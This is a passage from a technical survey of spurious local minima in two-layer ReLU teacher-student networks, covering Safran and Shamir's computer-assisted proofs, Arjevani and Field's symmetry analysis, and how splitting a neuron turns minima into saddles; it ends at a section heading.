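Let θ be the angle between w and v. Only the part of x in the plane of the two vectors matters. Write that part in polar coordinates, with length r and angle a measured from w. Then w·x = |w| r cos a and v·x = |v| r cos(a − θ), and both are positive exactly when a lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. The angle a is uniformly distributed and r² has expectation 2, so

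q(w, v) = (|w||v|/π) ∫ cos a cos(a − θ) da = (|w||v|/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

with the integral taken over that arc. This is the formula from the first section, written with the angle and for vectors of any length. For two unit vectors it gives ½ if they point the same way, 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite, since the two neurons are then never on together.

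The loss is a sum of these terms:

F = ½ Σ q(w_i, w_j) − Σ q(w_i, v_j) + ½ Σ q(v_i, v_j)

where each sum runs over all pairs (i, j). The derivative of q with respect to w is

∂q/∂w = (1/2π) (|v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v)

and the gradient of F with respect to w_i is therefore

½ w_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∂q(w_i, w_j)/∂w_i − Σ_j ∂q(w_i, v_j)/∂w_i

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each teacher vector v_j attracts w_i with a coefficient of (π − θ)/2π, while the other student vectors repel it with the same formula. The coefficient is ½ when student and teacher point the same way and falls to zero when they point in opposite directions, so a student neuron that points away from a teacher neuron is only weakly attracted to it.

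At a critical point, the gradient is zero for every neuron. In the resulting equations, the angles appear both inside and outside the sines and cosines. Safran and Shamir could not solve these equations, and they suspected that an exact expression for the solutions might not exist.

### Proving a minimum with a computer

Instead, they let gradient descent find a candidate and then proved that a true minimum lies next to it. The proof needs three numbers:

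- ε, an upper bound on the length of the gradient at the candidate
- λ, a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there
- B, an upper bound on the third derivative of the loss in any direction near the candidate

By Taylor's theorem, the loss at distance t from the candidate exceeds the loss at the candidate by at least

t (λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε)

At distance t from the candidate, the remaining slope can lower the loss by at most εt, the curvature raises it by at least λt²/2, and the third derivative limits how quickly that curvature can fade. If the combined lower bound on the change in loss is positive at some distance r, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r around the candidate than at its centre. Because the loss is continuous, it has a lowest point on the closed ball. This point cannot be on the sphere, so it lies inside and is a local minimum.

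In the smallest case, with six neurons, λ is at least 0.0047, and the formula in Safran and Shamir gives a B of about 59. Their radius of r = 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a gradient of length about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, the loss is higher than at the candidate at every distance from it between about 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The loss is 0.025 at the candidate and varies by less than 10⁻¹² inside the ball of radius r, so the minimum has positive loss and is spurious.

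Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, which would leave a gap in the proof. Safran and Shamir therefore calculated the bounds with software that guarantees as many digits as the user asks for. The smallest eigenvalue was the hardest to bound, because with 20 neurons the Hessian has 400 rows. They first computed approximate eigenvalues in ordinary arithmetic, then bounded the distance between the true Hessian and a matrix with exactly those eigenvalues. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can be off by more than that distance, so they subtracted the bound from the smallest approximate eigenvalue to get a lower bound on the true one.

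They also checked that no point in the ball has a zero neuron or two equal neurons, because the loss is not smooth enough at such points for the argument to work. Checking one candidate took from under a minute to a few hours.

### The theorem, and why it covers almost all teachers

The resulting theorem states that the loss has spurious minima for every matched width from m = k = 6 to m = k = 20, and for some students with one more neuron than the teacher. The computation stopped at 20, but Safran and Shamir expect larger networks to have such minima too. They did not prove that networks with fewer than six neurons have none.

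The theorem is about inputs with d = k dimensions, but the minima also exist in any higher dimension. Adding a zero to every weight vector for each extra dimension leaves the size of the gradient unchanged. The Hessian keeps its old eigenvalues and gains those of one k × k matrix, repeated once for each added dimension. Checking one extra dimension is therefore enough for all of them.

The teacher's vectors do not have to be exactly orthonormal either. In a high dimension, independent Gaussian vectors have almost the same length and are almost at right angles. With d = 1,000, the angle between two of them typically differs from 90° by about 2°. So after a rotation and a change of scale, a random teacher is close to an orthonormal one, and its loss is close to the loss in the theorem. The sphere around each minimum forms a barrier of a definite height, which a small enough change in the loss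 cannot remove. Safran and Shamir conclude that, for each width in the theorem, a random Gaussian teacher leads to spurious minima with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

### How often do random starts get stuck?

A minimum matters little in practice if training almost never reaches it. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size. They used a step size of 0.1 and a standard initialisation, in which the student's vectors start in random directions with about the same length as the teacher's. Each run continued until the gradient for every neuron was at most 10⁻⁹. No run stopped with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successes and failures were easy to tell apart. They then used the method above to verify that almost all the failed runs had ended at spurious minima.

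Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts for each size. Since the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, they tracked the vectors' inner products, which obey a closed set of equations under gradient flow, instead of training the weights directly. The following table shows the percentage of stuck runs in both experiments. The last two columns are averages over the spurious minima from the 1,000 runs.

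| Neurons (m = k) | Stuck, 1,000 runs | Stuck, 10,000 runs | Loss | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.025 | 0.0047 |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 21.8% | 21.2% | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 11 | 45.5% | 43.7% | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| 13 | 73.0% | 63.9% | 0.022 | 0.037 |
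| 14 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 18 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The two experiments agree well except at 13 neurons, where the gap of nine percentage points is too large to be chance. The older figure of 73% also breaks the otherwise smooth rise, so the newer one is probably more reliable. In both experiments, failure goes from very rare to almost certain as the matched width grows from 6 to 20. Wider networks are harder to train here because the teacher grows with the student. Adding even one neuron to the student alone greatly reduces the number of stuck runs.

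The stuck networks still approximate the teacher fairly well. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.17k, which is half the variance of the teacher's output. The loss at the spurious minima is about 2.5% of this for k = 6 and 1% for k = 20. The problem has no noise, and more training would not help, but someone who looked only at the loss might well mistake such a run for a success with a little noise left over.

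### The minimum with six neurons

Three of the 1,000 runs with six neurons got stuck, and all three stopped at the same point, up to the order of the neurons. Each row below is the weight vector of one student neuron, and each column is the direction of one teacher neuron:

| | v_1 | v_2 | v_3 | v_4 | v_5 | v_6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | −0.6015 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 |
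| w_2 | 0.3080 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w_3 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w_4 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w_5 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |
| w_6 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 |

Five neurons nearly match their teacher neurons. Each has a length of 1.04 and points about 18° away from its teacher, tilted towards v_1. The neuron w_1 should match v_1 but points 140° away from it and has a length of only 0.78.

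The closed formula lets us check the loss by hand. The q terms add up to 7.7244 over all pairs of student neurons, to 7.7244 over all student-teacher pairs, and to 7.7746 over all pairs of teacher neurons. The loss is therefore

½ · 7.7244 − 7.7244 + ½ · 7.7746 ≈ 0.025

The first two sums are equal because, at any critical point, scaling all the weight vectors up or down together does not change the loss to first order.

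We can see why w_1 does not turn round by splitting the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The absolute value is the same for a vector and its opposite, so only the linear half changes when a neuron's vector is reversed. Zimmermann and colleagues use this split to write the loss as two separate parts. One compares the absolute values, and the other is one eighth of the squared distance between the sum of the student's vectors and the sum of the teacher's.

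Suppose that five neurons matched their teachers exactly and the sixth were −v_1. The absolute values would match, but the sums would differ by 2v_1, and the loss would be 4/8 = 0.5. At the minimum, the five good neurons each tilt by 0.308 towards v_1. Together they contribute 1.54 in that direction, which more than cancels the −0.60 from w_1. The student's vectors add up to 0.94 along v_1 and 1.01 along each of the other directions, while the teacher's add up to 1 along every direction. The mismatch between the sums accounts for only 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025.

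Huang and colleagues call this compensation. The other neurons have corrected most of the error that would otherwise have turned w_1 around, and the gradient is now zero for every neuron. To reach the perfect solution, w_1 would have to turn around while the other five neurons lost their tilt. Any small step in that direction raises the loss, because all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive.

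The spurious minimum has 6 × 720 = 4,320 equivalent copies, because the student can miss any of the six teacher neurons and its own neurons can come in any order. The perfect solution has only 720. Yet nearly all runs with six neurons reach a perfect solution, so each spurious minimum must be reached from a far smaller region of starting points, and the number of minima is a poor guide to where training ends.

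### Beyond the original setting

Safran and Shamir fixed the output weights at 1. In practice, people train these weights too, but doing so does not remove the minima. A ReLU neuron with a positive output weight a and weight vector w computes the same function as one with output weight 1 and vector aw. At a local minimum, a small change to the output weights and vectors together therefore has the same effect as a small change to the vectors alone, which cannot lower the loss. The minima are no longer strict, because multiplying a neuron's output weight by any positive factor and dividing its vector by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged.

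Huang and colleagues found no sign that training the output weights helps gradient descent avoid local minima in networks of the same width. With 17 neurons, 13.24% of their runs reached a global minimum when they trained the output weights and 13.25% when they did not.

The noise from random examples does not necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step follows the same path as gradient flow if the input dimension is high enough and the learning rate small enough, though larger steps could change this. They also tried random teachers with 196, 392 and 784 input dimensions. The final losses still clustered around the same few values as for an orthonormal teacher, although the clusters were wider in lower dimensions.

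If the teacher's vectors are not at right angles, a much smaller network can get stuck. Zimmermann and colleagues found a spurious minimum for a student with three neurons, two inputs and trainable output weights. The teacher's three unit vectors point at 0°, 150° and 240°. Their proof also starts from a numerical candidate, and a computer has checked it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Having fewer than six neurons therefore does not rule out spurious minima in general.

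Spurious local minima also occur with finitely many examples. For a large enough Gaussian sample, the empirical loss is close to the population loss throughout the ball around a minimum. The empirical loss is therefore also higher on the ball's boundary than at its centre, so it has a local minimum inside. The teacher's weights still give zero loss, so this minimum is spurious too.

Photographs are not Gaussian and have no known teacher, so the percentages in the table can't be used to estimate how often an image classifier gets stuck.

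The theorem does not extend to deep networks either. The proof works by checking exact expressions for the loss, its gradient and its Hessian, which we can write down only with a closed formula for the expected product of two neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that this formula has no counterpart for deep networks.

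## What do the spurious minima look like, and can they be written down exactly?

The spurious minimum with six neurons has 36 weights but only five different values. Safran and Shamir noticed a similar regularity in all the minima they found. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for a Model Shallow Neural Network*, used this regularity to derive formulas for the minima that hold for arbitrarily large networks. The setting is the same as in the previous section, with Gaussian inputs, an orthonormal teacher and output weights of 1. Here the student and the teacher each have as many neurons as the input has dimensions (m = k = d).

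### Symmetry leaves only a few unknowns

The student's weights form a d × d matrix, with one row for each neuron and one column for each teacher direction. Reordering the rows only swaps neurons, so it leaves the loss unchanged. Reordering the columns also leaves the loss unchanged, because the teacher and the Gaussian distribution are symmetric in the coordinates.

The teacher's matrix is the identity, which doesn't change when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. With six neurons there are 720 such reorderings. The spurious minimum is unchanged by the 120 that leave the stray neuron w_1 and its direction v_1 in place. It therefore has only part of the teacher's symmetry, which Arjevani and Field call symmetry breaking, a term from physics.

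Some weight matrices are left unchanged by a chosen set of reorderings. Because these reorderings don't change the loss either, they can't change the gradient at such a matrix, so the gradient has the same pattern of equal entries as the matrix. A point where the loss is flat among matrices with this pattern is therefore a critical point of the full loss. If the set includes all joint reorderings of rows and columns, the matrices have one value on the diagonal and one everywhere else. Treating one neuron differently from the rest gives five unknowns, and treating two differently gives six, however large d is. For d = 20, this reduces 400 equations to at most six.

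A critical point found this way might not be a minimum, because the loss may still fall in a direction that breaks the pattern. To check, one has to compute the Hessian in all d² directions.

### Solving the case with two unknowns

Let every diagonal entry be a and every other entry be b. All the student's vectors then have the same length τ. Let Θ be the angle between any two of them, β the angle between a student vector and its own teacher vector, and α the angle between a student vector and any other teacher vector. Setting the gradient from the previous section to zero gives two equations:

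C a + (d − 1)(π − Θ) b = π − β

C b + (π − Θ)(a + (d − 2) b) = π − α

where C = π + (d − 1) sin Θ − (sin β + (d − 1) sin α)/τ

The angles depend on a and b, so the equations have no simple solution for a given finite d. But d appears in them only as a numerical parameter, so Arjevani and Field let it take any real value and start from the limit of infinite d, where the solution is simple.

Suppose that b shrinks like c/d as d grows and that a stays away from zero. The off-diagonal entries then matter less and less for the lengths and angles, so τ approaches |a|, and Θ and α approach right angles. The largest terms in the first equation add up to about d · a(1 − 1/|a|). Nothing else in the equation is large enough to cancel them, so |a| must approach 1. The second equation then becomes (π/2)(a + c) = π/2, or a + c = 1. This leaves two solutions:

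- a = 1 and c = 0, which is the teacher itself
- a = −1 and c = 2, where every neuron points almost directly away from its teacher neuron

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a unique curve of solutions leads from each of these limits back to large finite d. Matching the powers of d in the equations gives the coefficients one after another. For the reversed solution, the series begins

a = −1 + 2/d + …, b = 2/d + …

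At d = 6 these terms give −0.667 and 0.333, while the numerical solution is −0.663 and 0.331. In general the series contain powers of 1/√d, not just of 1/d, because the cosine is flat near π. A neuron whose cosine with its teacher is −1 + 2/d therefore makes an angle of about π − 2/√d with it. Arjevani and Field proved that the series converge for large enough d and suspect that they do so for all sizes of interest.

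### One reversed neuron

The same method with five unknowns gives the minimum that gradient descent found at d = 6. As d grows, w_1 approaches −v_1 and all the other neurons approach their teachers. The leading terms are:

| | Along its own teacher vector | Along v_1 | Along each other teacher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed neuron w_1 | −1 + 5.36/d | (same) | 4/(πd) |
| Each other neuron | 1 + 8/(πd²) | 2/d | −4/(πd²) |

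The other neurons' 2/d entries compensate for the reversed neuron. That neuron computes about ReLU(−x_1), which equals ReLU(x_1) − x_1, so without these entries the student's output would be too low by x_1. Each other neuron adds (2/d)x_1 when it is on, and about half of them are on for any given input, so together they add back the missing x_1.

The compensation is not exact, because the number of neurons that are on varies from input to input, typically by about √d/2. This leaves an error of order x_1/√d and a loss of 1/(2d). The smaller entries in the table cancel part of this error, and the loss becomes

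F ≈ (1/2 − 2/π²)/d ≈ 0.297/d

This spurious minimum therefore gets better as the network and its teacher grow, even though w_1 never turns round.

At d = 6 the formula gives 0.050, but the measured loss is 0.025, so the omitted terms are as large as the loss. The next term in the series, about −0.110/d^1.5, only lowers the estimate to 0.042. The formula for w_1 is even less accurate at this size, giving −0.11 for the entry along v_1 when the true value is −0.60. At d = 10,000, the first two corrections give −1 + 0.000534 for this entry, which agrees with the numerical solution to all the digits shown. The series describes large networks well but is only a rough guide at the sizes Safran and Shamir used in their experiments.

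### The families of minima

Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, list seven families of minima that exist for d ≥ 9. Their theorem also applies when the output weights are trainable, which only adds the freedom to rescale each neuron.

| Neurons that point away from their teachers | Copies for each copy of the perfect solution | Loss for large d |
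|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | d | 0.297/d |
| Two | d(d − 1)/2 | 0.595/d |
| Three | d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 | 0.892/d |
| All but two | d(d − 1)/2 | tends to 0.182 |
| All but one | d | tends to 0.182 |
| All | 1 | tends to 0.182 |

As long as only a few neurons are reversed, each adds the same amount to the leading term of the loss. At d = 20, the leading term is 0.015 for one reversed neuron, 0.030 for two and 0.045 for three. In Safran and Shamir's results, the average loss of the stuck runs rose from 0.020 with nine neurons to 0.033 with 20, even though the loss of each of these families falls as d grows. This is probably because larger networks seem to stop more often with several neurons reversed.

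The limit, about 0.182, is exactly 1/2 − 1/π. When all the neurons are reversed, neuron i computes approximately ReLU(−x_i + 2s/d), where s is the sum of all the inputs. The shift 2s/d is of order 1/√d, since s is of order √d. This shift makes the student's average output correct for any given s, but the output still varies around that average. By the central limit theorem, the remaining error for large d behaves like √(1 − 2/π) times the product of two independent standard Gaussian variables, so half its mean square is 1/2 − 1/π.

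The loss approaches this limit slowly, because the next term is −0.424/√d. At d = 100 the loss is still only about 0.14, which is about 50 times the loss with one reversed neuron but small compared with the loss of about 17 for the best constant prediction.

### From saddle to minimum at d ≈ 5.71

Because the formulas accept fractional values of d, Arjevani and Field could vary d continuously and track the Hessian along the family with one reversed neuron. They found that its smallest eigenvalue crosses zero at d ≈ 5.71. The critical point is a saddle below that value and a minimum above it.

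This agrees with the computer searches, which found no spurious minima below six neurons. Six is just above the crossing, so the minimum there is very shallow in one direction, which may be why so few runs stop at it. Adding neurons to the student alone can turn such minima back into saddles, as later sections explain.

### Curvature does not reveal which minima are spurious

Symmetry also simplifies the Hessian. It has d² eigenvalues, but at a matrix with one diagonal and one off-diagonal value, at most seven of them are different, whatever d is. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, gives their leading values when only the hidden weights are trainable:

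| Eigenvalue | How many | Number at d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 | d(d − 1)/2 | 190 |
| 1/4 | d − 1 | 19 |
| 1/4 + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.409 | d(d − 3)/2 | 170 |
| About d/(2π) | 1 | 1 |
| About d/4 | d | 20 |

Nearly all the eigenvalues are small constants, but d + 1 grow in proportion to d. The eigenvalues near d/4 come from the part of the loss that compares the sum of the student's vectors with the sum of the teacher's. If all the neurons move in the same direction, their effects on this sum add up, so the loss rises steeply.

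Researchers have seen a similar pattern in trained networks since the early 1990s, with most eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger. Arjevani and Field say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first rigorous derivation of this pattern for ReLU networks with two trainable layers and arbitrarily many inputs. The resemblance does not show that practical networks have symmetric minima, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

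The values in the table apply to both the perfect solution and the spurious minima, because their eigenvalues differ only by terms of order 1/√d. In this problem, when d is large, any measure of flatness that uses only the Hessian's eigenvalues therefore gives almost the same result for a perfect network as for one in which every neuron points the wrong way. This bears on an old hypothesis that networks at flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in all directions, predict new data better than those at sharp minima.

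In small networks, the spurious minima are flatter in their flattest direction than the perfect solution is in its own. At the perfect solution, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is exactly 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, for all the sizes that Safran and Shamir studied. At the spurious minima they found, it averaged between 0.005 and 0.039. The difference shrinks slowly as d grows. With one reversed neuron, its leading term is 1/(π²√d), which at d = 100 is still 11% of the perfect solution's eigenvalue.

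This is weaker evidence against the flat-minima hypothesis than it may seem, because the hypothesis is usually about networks that fit a finite training set equally well but differ on new data. Here the loss is the expected loss on new data, so it distinguishes good minima from bad ones without considering curvature. The result does show that flatness doesn't indicate whether a minimum is global. Arjevani and Field add that other measures of a minimum's width might still distinguish global minima from spurious ones.

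### Minima that gradient descent does not find

The families in which all or nearly all neurons are reversed are local minima, but no one has seen gradient descent reach them from standard random weights. Arjevani calls them hidden minima. Gradient descent does reach the families with a few reversed neurons, but their loss approaches zero as d grows, so the worst minima seem to have little effect on training in practice.

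Hidden minima can attract gradient descent when the starting weights already have the right symmetry, which ordinary random starts lack. Arjevani and Field ran gradient descent with six neurons from random points in the five-parameter set of symmetric weights described earlier. It reached four minima about equally often: the perfect solution and the minima with one, five and six reversed neurons. The minimum with six reversed neurons has a loss of 0.056, more than twice the loss with one.

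The number of copies cannot explain the difference, because there are exactly as many minima with one reversed neuron as with all but one reversed. The starting loss cannot explain it either. The loss at a random start is at least ten times higher than at either kind of minimum, so descent does not start too low to reach the hidden ones. The leading terms of the Hessian are also the same for both kinds.

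Arjevani therefore computed the next terms, which do differ. The smallest eigenvalue falls below 0.091 by about 1/(π√d) at the hidden minima he studied but by only 1/(π²√d) at the minimum with one reversed neuron. The directions with the smallest eigenvalue also differ in kind. With 20 neurons, 171 independent directions have this eigenvalue when all the neurons are reversed, and 18 do when only one is.

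Arjevani drew a small sphere around each minimum, found the point on it with the lowest loss, and followed that point as the sphere grew. This traces the curve out of the minimum along which the loss rises most slowly, starting along the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Leaving a hidden minimum along this curve breaks more of the symmetry, because at least two more neurons must become different from the rest, whereas one is enough at the other minima.

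He also followed such curves numerically until they met another critical point or split. With seven neurons, the shortest curve had length 0.29 for the minimum with all but one neuron reversed and 0.31 for the minimum with one reversed. With 20 neurons, the lengths were 1.01 and 0.81. The length of the shortest curve alone therefore does not distinguish hidden minima from the others.

These results can be used to recognise a hidden minimum from its surroundings, but they do not explain why descent avoids it. The reason is presumably the path descent takes from its random start. A teacher neuron only weakly attracts student neurons that point away from it, so it would be surprising if nearly all the student neurons ended up pointing away from their teachers. This is only a heuristic, and Arjevani and Field wrote in 2021 that the reasons were not yet understood.

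### How far the method reaches

The method needs a symmetric problem. Arjevani and Field also tried a teacher with ten neurons, two of which had larger weights than the rest. The spurious minima were correspondingly less symmetric, which supports the general principle but leaves more unknowns to solve for. A teacher with no symmetry would leave all d² unknowns. If the teacher is only approximately orthonormal, the minima still exist but the formulas are only approximate.

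The series also depend on the closed formula for Gaussian inputs, but the symmetry does not. Arjevani and Field found equally symmetric critical points when each input was uniform between −1 and 1, though not when each was uniform between 0 and 2. Extra input dimensions cause no difficulty, but a student with more neurons than the teacher requires different tools. Arjevani has announced extensions to networks with thresholds and to deep networks.

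The theorem proves that the listed minima exist, but not that every minimum is symmetric. Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, goes some way towards explaining why the observed ones are. A small example is the function

h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y²

which does not change if we swap x and y or reverse the sign of either. It has a maximum at the origin, which has all of these symmetries. Its other eight critical points are four saddles on the axes and four minima on the diagonals. Each of them has lost most of the symmetry but still survives one reflection.

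Arjevani proves a similar result for typical functions with the symmetry of the neural network's loss, where "typical" means all functions outside an exceptional set. A curve like the ones he used to study hidden minima joins a symmetric critical point to any other critical point close enough to it, and the second point has at least as much symmetry as the curve. The perfect solution is highly symmetric, so nearby critical points tend to share part of its symmetry. But the theorem doesn't cover critical points far away, and a particular loss could in principle belong to the exceptional set. Asymmetric spurious minima may therefore exist in this problem too.

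## What happens to a local minimum when a neuron is added?

The spurious minima in the last two sections occur in students with exactly as many neurons as their teacher. After a neuron is added, the student can still compute every function it could before, so each old minimum corresponds to a point with the same loss in the larger network's loss landscape. But the new neuron's weights add directions to the landscape, and if the loss falls along one of them, that point is now a saddle.

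### How a wider network inherits critical points

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function σ and trainable output weights. They showed that each critical point of a network gives rise to whole lines of critical points in a network with one more neuron. There are two ways to construct them:

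- Split a neuron. Replace a neuron that has input weights w and output weight a by two neurons with the same input weights w and output weights αa and (1 − α)a. For any number α, the two copies together compute what the old neuron did. The gradient for each copy is the old neuron's gradient with some entries multiplied by α or 1 − α, so it is still zero.
- Add a silent neuron. Give the new neuron an output weight of zero, and input weights that are all zero apart from the threshold, which can take any value.

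Adding a silent neuron always produces a saddle. Changing the neuron's input weights doesn't change the loss, but it generally makes the gradient with respect to its output weight non-zero, so points with lower loss lie arbitrarily close by. Splitting a neuron can produce either a saddle or a minimum, depending on the neuron.

In a ReLU student with output weights fixed at 1, we split a neuron with weight vector w into two neurons with weight vectors αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. Both are active on the same inputs, and their outputs add up to ReLU(w·x).

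### A test for ReLU neurons

To see whether the loss can now fall, we can move the two parts in opposite directions, to αw + tu and (1 − α)w − tu, where u is a unit vector and t is small. For most inputs, the parts are both on or both off, so their combined output stays the same. Only when w·x is close to zero can one be on and the other off, and the pair's output then exceeds the old neuron's by up to t|u·x|.

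For a fixed value of u·x, the graph of this excess against w·x is a triangle with height t|u·x| and base t|u·x|(1/α + 1/(1 − α)), so its area is (t²/2)(u·x)²(1/α + 1/(1 − α)). When t is small, we can approximate the triangle by a Dirac delta δ at w·x = 0, multiplied by this area.

The loss, ½E[error²], changes by E[error × excess] + ½E[excess²]. The excess is of size t on a fraction of the inputs that is also of order t, so the squared term is only of order t³. To second order, then,

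change in loss ≈ (t²/2) (1/α + 1/(1 − α)) · E[error · (u·x)² · δ(w·x)]

where the error is the student's output minus the teacher's. There is no first-order term.

Moving the two parts apart can only increase the student's output, and it does so near the plane w·x = 0, where the old neuron switches on. If the student's output there is too low on average, weighted by (u·x)², the loss falls and the old minimum has become a saddle. α affects how fast the loss falls but not whether it falls. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) derives the same expression from the Hessian of the split network.

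### Splitting the minimum with six neurons

With Gaussian inputs and a teacher made of unit vectors v_1, …, v_k, the expectation in the test has a closed form. Its average over all directions u is especially simple. For neuron i it is

(1/(2π|w_i|)) · (Σ_{j≠i} |w_j| sin θ(w_i, w_j) − Σ_j sin θ(w_i, v_j))

where θ is the angle between two vectors. If this average is negative, the test must be negative in at least one direction.

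In the six-neuron minimum described earlier, the two sums are 5.19 and 5.43 for the stray neuron w_1, and 4.94 and 5.26 for each of the others. The average is therefore negative for all six neurons. The full formula also shows that the expectation is negative in every direction perpendicular to the neuron. It lies between −0.05 and −0.09 for w_1 and between −0.04 and −0.12 for the others.

Splitting any of the six neurons therefore turns this minimum into a saddle. If we split w_1 into equal halves, the loss falls by up to about 0.18t². For the other neurons, it falls by up to 0.24t². In those cases, the best direction is mostly along v_1, the teacher neuron that the student had failed to match, so one of the halves begins to match it.

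### When splitting must create a saddle

Safran and colleagues prove that a large class of spurious minima can be turned into saddles by splitting a neuron. If the student has at most as many neurons as the teacher, and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, then at least one neuron gives a saddle when split, whatever the value of α.

The proof applies the average above to the student's longest neuron. Sines are at most 1, so the sum over the other student neurons is at most their total length. That total length is at most k − 1, because the longest neuron is at least as long as the average. The sum over the teacher neurons is at least k − 1, because each sine is at least as large as its square and the squared cosines with orthonormal vectors add up to at most 1. The difference is therefore at most zero, and it can be zero for every choice of longest neuron only at a perfect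 solution.

At the six-neuron minimum, the lengths add up to 5.98, just under the limit of 6. Safran and colleagues could not prove that every minimum satisfies the condition, so they checked it numerically. For each matched width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 standard random starts and from 100 more with very long weight vectors. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and splitting any neuron at any of these minima gave a saddle, as in the six-neuron example.

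The theorem covers only points inherited by splitting. A wider student could also have new spurious minima that have no counterpart in the narrower network. The next section discusses how many extra neurons are enough to remove the known families.

### Smooth activations and minima that survive

For a smooth activation function, we move the copies' input weights to w + tu/α and w − tu/(1 − α), so that the first-order changes again cancel. The change in loss is then

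(t²/2) (1/α + 1/(1 − α)) · E[error · a σ″(w·x) · (u·x)²]

The second derivative σ″, multiplied by the output weight a, replaces the delta. Unlike in the ReLU case, σ″ can be negative as well as positive, and α doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. The factor 1/α + 1/(1 − α) equals 1/(α(1 − α)), so it is negative when α is outside this range.

Fukumizu and Amari used this to classify the points on the line, assuming that the Hessian at the old minimum has only positive eigenvalues. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, dropped this assumption and allowed any number of copies, each with its own share of the old output weight. The shares add up to 1 but can be negative. The following table shows where the minima are if the old point was a local minimum with positive loss:

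| Expectation E[…] in the test | Two copies | Three or more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for every u | Minima for 0 < α < 1, saddles elsewhere | Minima if all shares are positive, saddles otherwise |
| Negative for every u | Minima for α < 0 or α > 1, saddles elsewhere | Minima if one share is positive and all others are negative, saddles otherwise |
| Positive for some u, negative for others | Only saddles | Only saddles |

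Minima and saddles can therefore lie on the same flat set, which Ding and colleagues call a stationary plateau. If the test is non-zero in at least one direction, some combinations of shares always give a saddle, such as 1, 1 and −1 for three copies. But a neuron whose output does not respond to small changes in its weights produces only minima, because moving its copies slightly has no effect.

They also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives saddles, so although splitting can remove a spurious minimum, it cannot turn a saddle into one. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, had already shown this for strict saddles.

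A minimum can survive in a network with one input and no thresholds, because there is only one direction u, up to sign, so the test cannot be positive for some directions and negative for others. Fukumizu and Amari fitted one sigmoid neuron to 100 examples of the function 2σ(x) − σ(4x) with a little noise, and then split the neuron into two equal copies. Two neurons can represent the function exactly, but the test was positive, so the split point was a spurious minimum. They checked this by evaluating the loss at a million random points nearby, and the loss was higher at all of them.

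Such a minimum can slow training without stopping it permanently. Training on one example at a time adds noise, which moves the weights along the flat segment until they reach its saddle part, where they escape. In a simulation with two inputs and three neurons, the error hardly fell for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly.

In larger networks, the test has to keep the same sign in many more directions, which seems to be rare. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two inputs and up to five neurons from random starting points. Between 10% and 30% of the runs converged to a point with duplicated neurons when the networks had no thresholds, but almost none did when they had thresholds. For networks with several outputs or several hidden layers, they cite a proof that a minimum survives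 only if, in addition, a second matrix is zero, which makes survival even less likely.

The same test can be used to grow a network. *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (2019) trains a small network until it stops improving, then decides whether to split each neuron using the smallest eigenvalue of its "splitting matrix", which contains the expectation from the test. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) adds that if this eigenvalue is negative, two equal copies that move apart along the corresponding eigenvector lower the loss as much as any small split into more copies could. If no eigenvalue is negative, gradient descent pushes the copies back together.

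### One extra neuron connects the perfect solutions

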